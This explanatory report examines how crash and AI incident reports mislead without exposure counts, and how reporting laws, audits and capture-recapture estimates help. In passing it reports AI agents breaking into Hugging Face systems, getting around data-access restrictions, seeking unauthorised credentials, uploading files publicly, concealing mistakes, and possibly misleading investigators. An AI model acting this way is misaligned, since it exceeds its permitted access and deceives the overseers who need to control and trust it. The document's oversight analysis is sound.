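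Towing, an apparently objective sign of a crash's severity, can depend on company policy. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found 791 crashes across all companies in which only the driverless car was towed, and 159 in which only the other vehicle was. Other vehicles usually hit the driverless car while it was stationary, so damage alone can't explain the difference. Companies often tow a car that cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight.

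Driverless cars also travel empty between passengers, when they have no occupants who could be injured. In the same paper, 28% of driverless crashes caused an injury, compared with 66% of crashes with human drivers. Among driverless cars with someone inside, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Fewer injuries benefit the public, but better driving doesn't explain the whole reduction.

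Most of these analyses come from Waymo employees. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the company with the best data may also have an interest in the result. Waymo publishes its mileage and the human crash counts for each map cell, so others can repeat the adjustment. The IIHS study also found a large reduction using a different method, although it relied on Waymo's mileage. For other companies, researchers usually have crash counts but no exposure data.

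The cars' software changes while the miles accumulate. Waymo combines results from all releases because smaller groups would give less precise results, but this could hide a bad release. If a new version had twice the usual rate of injury crashes and drove 10 million miles before anyone corrected it, Waymo's overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.69 per million miles.

Omitting the effect of the software version also distorts Jang's forecasts for new cities. The median forecasts for Miami, Boston and Denver are between 0.7 and 1.2 crashes per million miles, far below the rate in any of the four existing cities. Jang estimates that the main version, which accounts for about 99% of the crashes, multiplies the rate by about six. Including that effect would raise the forecasts to between 4 and 7, much closer to Waymo's crash rates so far.

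## AI incident reports: pooling counts without a known number of uses

Driverless-car companies know how far their cars have driven, and somebody usually notices a crash. People are less likely to notice when a chatbot or AI agent does something harmful, and those who do may not tell a regulator or the public. The reports they make rarely include how many times people used the model without trouble.

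### From harmful events to reports

On average, the number of reports from a deployment is

reports = uses × harm rate × chance of being noticed × chance of being reported once noticed.

In an invented example, deployments A and B are equally safe, but A's operator monitors the model more closely and reports problems more readily.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmful events | 100 | 100 |
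| Chance of being noticed | 62.5% | 10% |
| Chance of being reported once noticed | 80% | 50% |
| Reports | 50 | 5 |

Someone who saw only the last row would conclude that A is ten times as dangerous as B. Dividing by the number of uses doesn't correct this, because both deployments have a million uses. Together they produce 27.5 reports per million uses, although the true harm rate is 100 per million. A also supplies 91% of the reports, so a list of the most common failures would mostly reflect A. Similarly, clients that seldom respond lose weight in federated averaging.

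B's five reports could mean that it had five harmful events and reported them all, or that it had 1,000 and reported one in 200. If the reports are true and none is a duplicate, they show only that at least five events happened.

Trends can mislead too. Suppose B halves its harmful events to 50 and also improves its monitoring, so that it notices 60% of them instead of 10%. Its reports would rise from 5 to 15.

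A legal duty to report changes only the last factor directly. If B had to report everything it noticed, its reports would rise from 5 to 10, but the 90 events it didn't notice would still go unreported. B might also monitor less, since it would have to report whatever it found.

Reports can also arrive long after the event. SecurityWeek describes an incident from January 2026 that Anthropic disclosed only in September. Hoefer (2026) describes another case in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. A model misbehaved in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the affected police department heard in early October. A chart of incidents by month will therefore show too few in recent months unless the analyst adjusts for the delay, which requires the dates of both the event and the report for each incident.

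### Reporting rules and disclosures in late 2026

No US federal law clearly requires an AI company to report that its agent has broken into someone else's systems, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). State laws, EU law and voluntary disclosures cover some of these events.

| Channel | Who reports | What they report | Information about use |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Whether the incident involved internal use, but no count of uses |
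| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents, without undue delay | The Act requires no count of uses |
| White House task force | AI developers | Incidents involving their models, immediately | Not settled; officials were still designing the process in the autumn |
| US agencies' October practices | Mainly organisations that train or evaluate agents, voluntarily | Control incidents and near-misses | The definitions cover events, not amounts of use |
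| OpenAI's September process | OpenAI, voluntarily | Misbehaviour that employees flag | Some cases come with their setting, such as training |
| Anthropic's October report | Anthropic, voluntarily | Four categories of unintended action | Covers testing and internal use, grouped by behaviour |

California's reporting threshold is high because its definition of an incident mainly covers deaths, injuries and greatly increased risks of catastrophe. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California officials said that this did not meet the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Fischer and Presta write that no breakout so far has clearly met it. From the beginning of 2027, laws in New York and Illinois will shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours, but they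 use essentially the same definition.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that SB 53 is partly meant to generate evidence for future policy. Given the law's reporting threshold, even perfect compliance would reveal little about how often agents escape their controls.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta say it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report it. The AI Act's definition of a reportable incident arguably leaves out a break-in that causes no death or injury, serious property damage, violation of fundamental rights or disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding.

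In October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents and quickly remedy any harm. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) Hoefer reports that the task force then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the reporting process.

The voluntary practices appeared a day later in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It defines a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise human oversight or the operator's limits on the task. A *near-miss* is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The agencies also recommend that companies give outsiders a way to report incidents to them, which could make a company more likely to notice a problem.

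OpenAI disclosed six incidents in September in which its models concealed mistakes, sought credentials they weren't authorised to use, uploaded files to public sites or communicated between training environments that were supposed to be separate. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) also describes the company's new process, in which any employee can flag a suspected case. OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases take longer.

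Anthropic says the cases in its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) had minimal real-world impact. They include submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting around restrictions on access to data. Some involved government websites, and Anthropic briefed the White House and notified the agencies. Anthropic left out the organisations' names and some details to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, which is sensible but makes it harder for outsiders to check whether another report describes the same event.

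### Compliance data are not an evaluation

In September 2026, Lin and colleagues argued that people often treat data collected for monitoring or legal compliance as if someone had designed them to compare systems. They use driverless cars to distinguish three grades of evidence:

1. *Monitoring records* make events visible. For example, California collected reports of how often test cars' automated driving disengaged.
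2. *Incident reports*, such as the crash reports that NHTSA collects, help regulators watch for safety problems. They may be incomplete or unverified, and several can describe the same crash.
3. *Exposure-adjusted studies*, such as those that calculate crash rates per mile, can support comparisons between systems, but only for the conditions that they match.

A company could have fewer disengagements than its competitors because it tested on easier roads. California's Department of Motor Vehicles says the disengagement reports describe each company's own activity and are not a comparison between companies.

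Lin and colleagues recommend writing an "evaluation contract" that first states the claim to be tested, then specifies the outcome, the exposure, the conditions of use, how the data arise and who controls them. They note that a company that doesn't record exposure from the start may be unable to reconstruct it later. The contract is still a concept, and they don't test it or estimate any failure rates.

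Lin and colleagues' three grades suit driverless cars better than chatbots. The second grade differs from the third mainly in exposure, and dividing crashes by miles works fairly well because people notice most serious crashes. In the example of A and B, the analyst knows the exposure exactly, but the comparison is still wrong by a factor of ten. Lin and colleagues treat differences in what companies record as a separate problem, which may be larger than the exposure problem for AI incidents.

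### What pooled reports can show

Pooling reports is still worthwhile because some failures are so rare that the operator of any one deployment will probably miss them. Suppose a failure happens once in ten million uses, and 50 deployments have a million uses each. The chance that it happens in a given deployment is about 10%. If operators notice and report a fifth of such events, the chance of a report from that deployment is about 2%. The chance of at least one report across all 50 deployments is 63%.

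A single verified report also proves that a failure is possible, even if nobody knows the number of uses or the chance that the failure is noticed. Other developers can then look for the same failure in their own records. Matias and Zhang (2026) report in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that, after the Hugging Face incident, several developers found similar incidents they had not previously discovered or disclosed.

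This search also made companies more likely to notice incidents, including old ones, so the many disclosures in late 2026 don't by themselves show that agents had started to misbehave more often. Fried and Sabin note that the earliest of OpenAI's six incidents had happened almost a year before.

Hoefer argues that a growing body of reports could also show which controls fail repeatedly, which safeguards catch the failures, and which alarming events rarely lead to harm. These patterns can help engineers even when the failure rate is unknown. But conspicuous failures will be overrepresented in the reports. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, covers a failure that users were likely to notice. A user who gets a plausible but false answer may never notice or report it.

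An absence of reports is weak evidence of safety. If a deployment has 100 harmful events and each has a 1% chance of being noticed and reported, there is a 37% chance that nobody reports any of them.

### Counting uses by type of deployment

If companies published the number of uses for each type of deployment, analysts could calculate the number of reports per use for each type. A difference between these rates would reflect a difference in harm only if incidents were equally likely to be noticed and reported in each type. To track harm over time, analysts would need that likelihood to stay constant.

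Matias and Zhang recommend judging an AI system's risk by its autonomy, its tools and the setting in which people use it. These would also be useful strata for counting. A million short chats and a million long agent sessions create very different opportunities for harm, so anyone reporting a count should also define one use.

Anthropic's review of its cybersecurity tests is a rare incident report with a known denominator, the number of transcripts scanned. SecurityWeek reports that a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts, all from tests in which Anthropic believed the models had internet access, found three incidents. That is about 2 per 100,000 transcripts, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 6 if each incident is independent and the scan missed none.

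That rate can't be applied to ordinary customers. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models were deliberately run without their usual cyber safeguards, and an error in the test environment gave them internet access.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer may not know how often it is used or what incidents occur. Matias and Zhang want reporting to include the companies between the developer and the user. Those companies could supply part of the missing count, but it would still exclude people who run a model privately.

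### Common definitions

Analysts can add reports from different companies only if the companies count the same things. The October practices exclude cases caused primarily by an attacker's hidden instructions, so a company that includes such cases will report more incidents than an equally safe one that follows the practices.

The joint document counts a control incident whether or not it affects anyone outside the organisation, but the NSA's press release describes such incidents as having "real-world impacts" (NSA, 2026). Older definitions don't solve the problem either. Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that existing federal definitions of a security incident don't fit cases where an agent causes harm while using access it was allowed to have (summarised in Technology Policy Institute, 2026).

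Companies also need to agree on what counts as one incident. In one of Anthropic's cases, a model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a government website over several months. This could count as one incident, 20 incidents, or one incident per test run. One of OpenAI's six incidents involved 27 separate model-written summaries.

A regulator could check whether companies apply a definition consistently by sending them all the same case descriptions and comparing their answers. Anchor items serve a similar purpose for annotators working in different languages. Even if the companies agreed on every case, the regulator would still not know how many events nobody noticed.

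GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near-misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Near-misses should be more common than serious incidents, so trends would be easier to detect. But a fall in near-misses indicates a fall in serious incidents only if the ratio between the two stays roughly constant. A new safeguard might change that ratio by preventing minor problems but not serious ones.

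### Independent investigation

An investigation can establish whether a report is true, what caused the event and which safeguards failed. GovAI wants investigations to be mandatory for sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses, and wants the law to specify which data developers must keep. If a developer hasn't kept the relevant logs, an investigator may have to rely on the developer's own account.

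Anthropic's first scan missed a separate batch of transcripts, which the company found while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator. A scan of that batch revealed the incident from January. An outside investigation can therefore improve a company's search, but it doesn't give the total number of unreported incidents. To estimate that total, investigators would need to know how likely their search was to find each incident.

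Matias and Zhang also argue that training can give models an incentive to mislead investigators, and that researchers lack reliable methods for preventing this. An investigation that relies on a model's explanation is therefore less trustworthy than one that reconstructs the model's actions from logs.

### Random audits

An auditor can estimate the number of unreported events by reviewing a random sample of all uses. Suppose the auditor reviews 100,000 of B's million uses and finds 10 harmful events. The estimate for all of B is then 100 events, with a 95% confidence interval of about 48 to 184. Since B submitted only five reports, it probably reported between 3% and 10% of its harmful events.

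A smaller audit wouldn't help much. An auditor who checks 10,000 uses should expect to find one event and has a 37% chance of finding none. Sampling risky uses more heavily and reweighting the results can reduce the number of uses the auditor has to check, provided the auditor still checks some of the less risky ones.

The estimate is valid only if the sample comes from the complete set of uses and the auditor recognises every harmful event. If the auditor recognises half of them, the estimate will be half the true number on average. Some harm also happens outside the logs, such as when a user falls ill after following bad medical advice. The batch that Anthropic's first scan missed shows that even the developer can be wrong about which records belong in the set.

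A different audit could measure how often companies report what they notice. OpenAI's process lets employees flag cases for review, so an auditor could compare the flagged cases with those that OpenAI discloses. If B's employees flagged 10 harmful events and B reported 5, then B would report about 50% of the events it notices, assuming that employees flag everything they notice. This audit would not detect the 90 events that they missed.

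### Comparing two reporting channels

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch, releasing them and counting how many marked animals appear in a second catch. With two sources of incident reports, the same calculation is

estimated number of events = (events in first source × events in second source) / events in both.

Suppose A has 100 harmful events. Its operator reports 50 of them, and its users separately report 20. If the two sources are independent, about 10 events should appear in both, and the estimated total is 50 × 20/10 = 100. This calculation doesn't require the number of uses, but calculating a harm rate would.

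The independence assumption is hard to meet. If both sources tend to notice the most conspicuous events, 16 might appear in both, and the estimate would fall to 62.5. If the operator mainly watches for break-ins while users mainly notice bad advice, only two events might overlap, and the estimate would be 500. The reports must also contain enough detail to show when two of them describe the same event.

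With few reports, there may be no estimate. If B's operator reports 5 of the 100 events and its users independently report 20, there is about a 32% chance that no event will appear in both sets of reports.

Many of the current reporting channels are not independent. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers incidents that Anthropic had already disclosed. The OECD monitor draws on published articles, so the overlap shows only that the disclosure attracted attention. Other channels cover different activities. For example, the incident with a Claude model that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August came from the institute's own tests.

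An outside report can still reveal that a company's disclosures are incomplete. In September, researchers reported that AI agents had written thousands of posts on a little-used German wiki. OpenAI then acknowledged that the agents were its own and that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).
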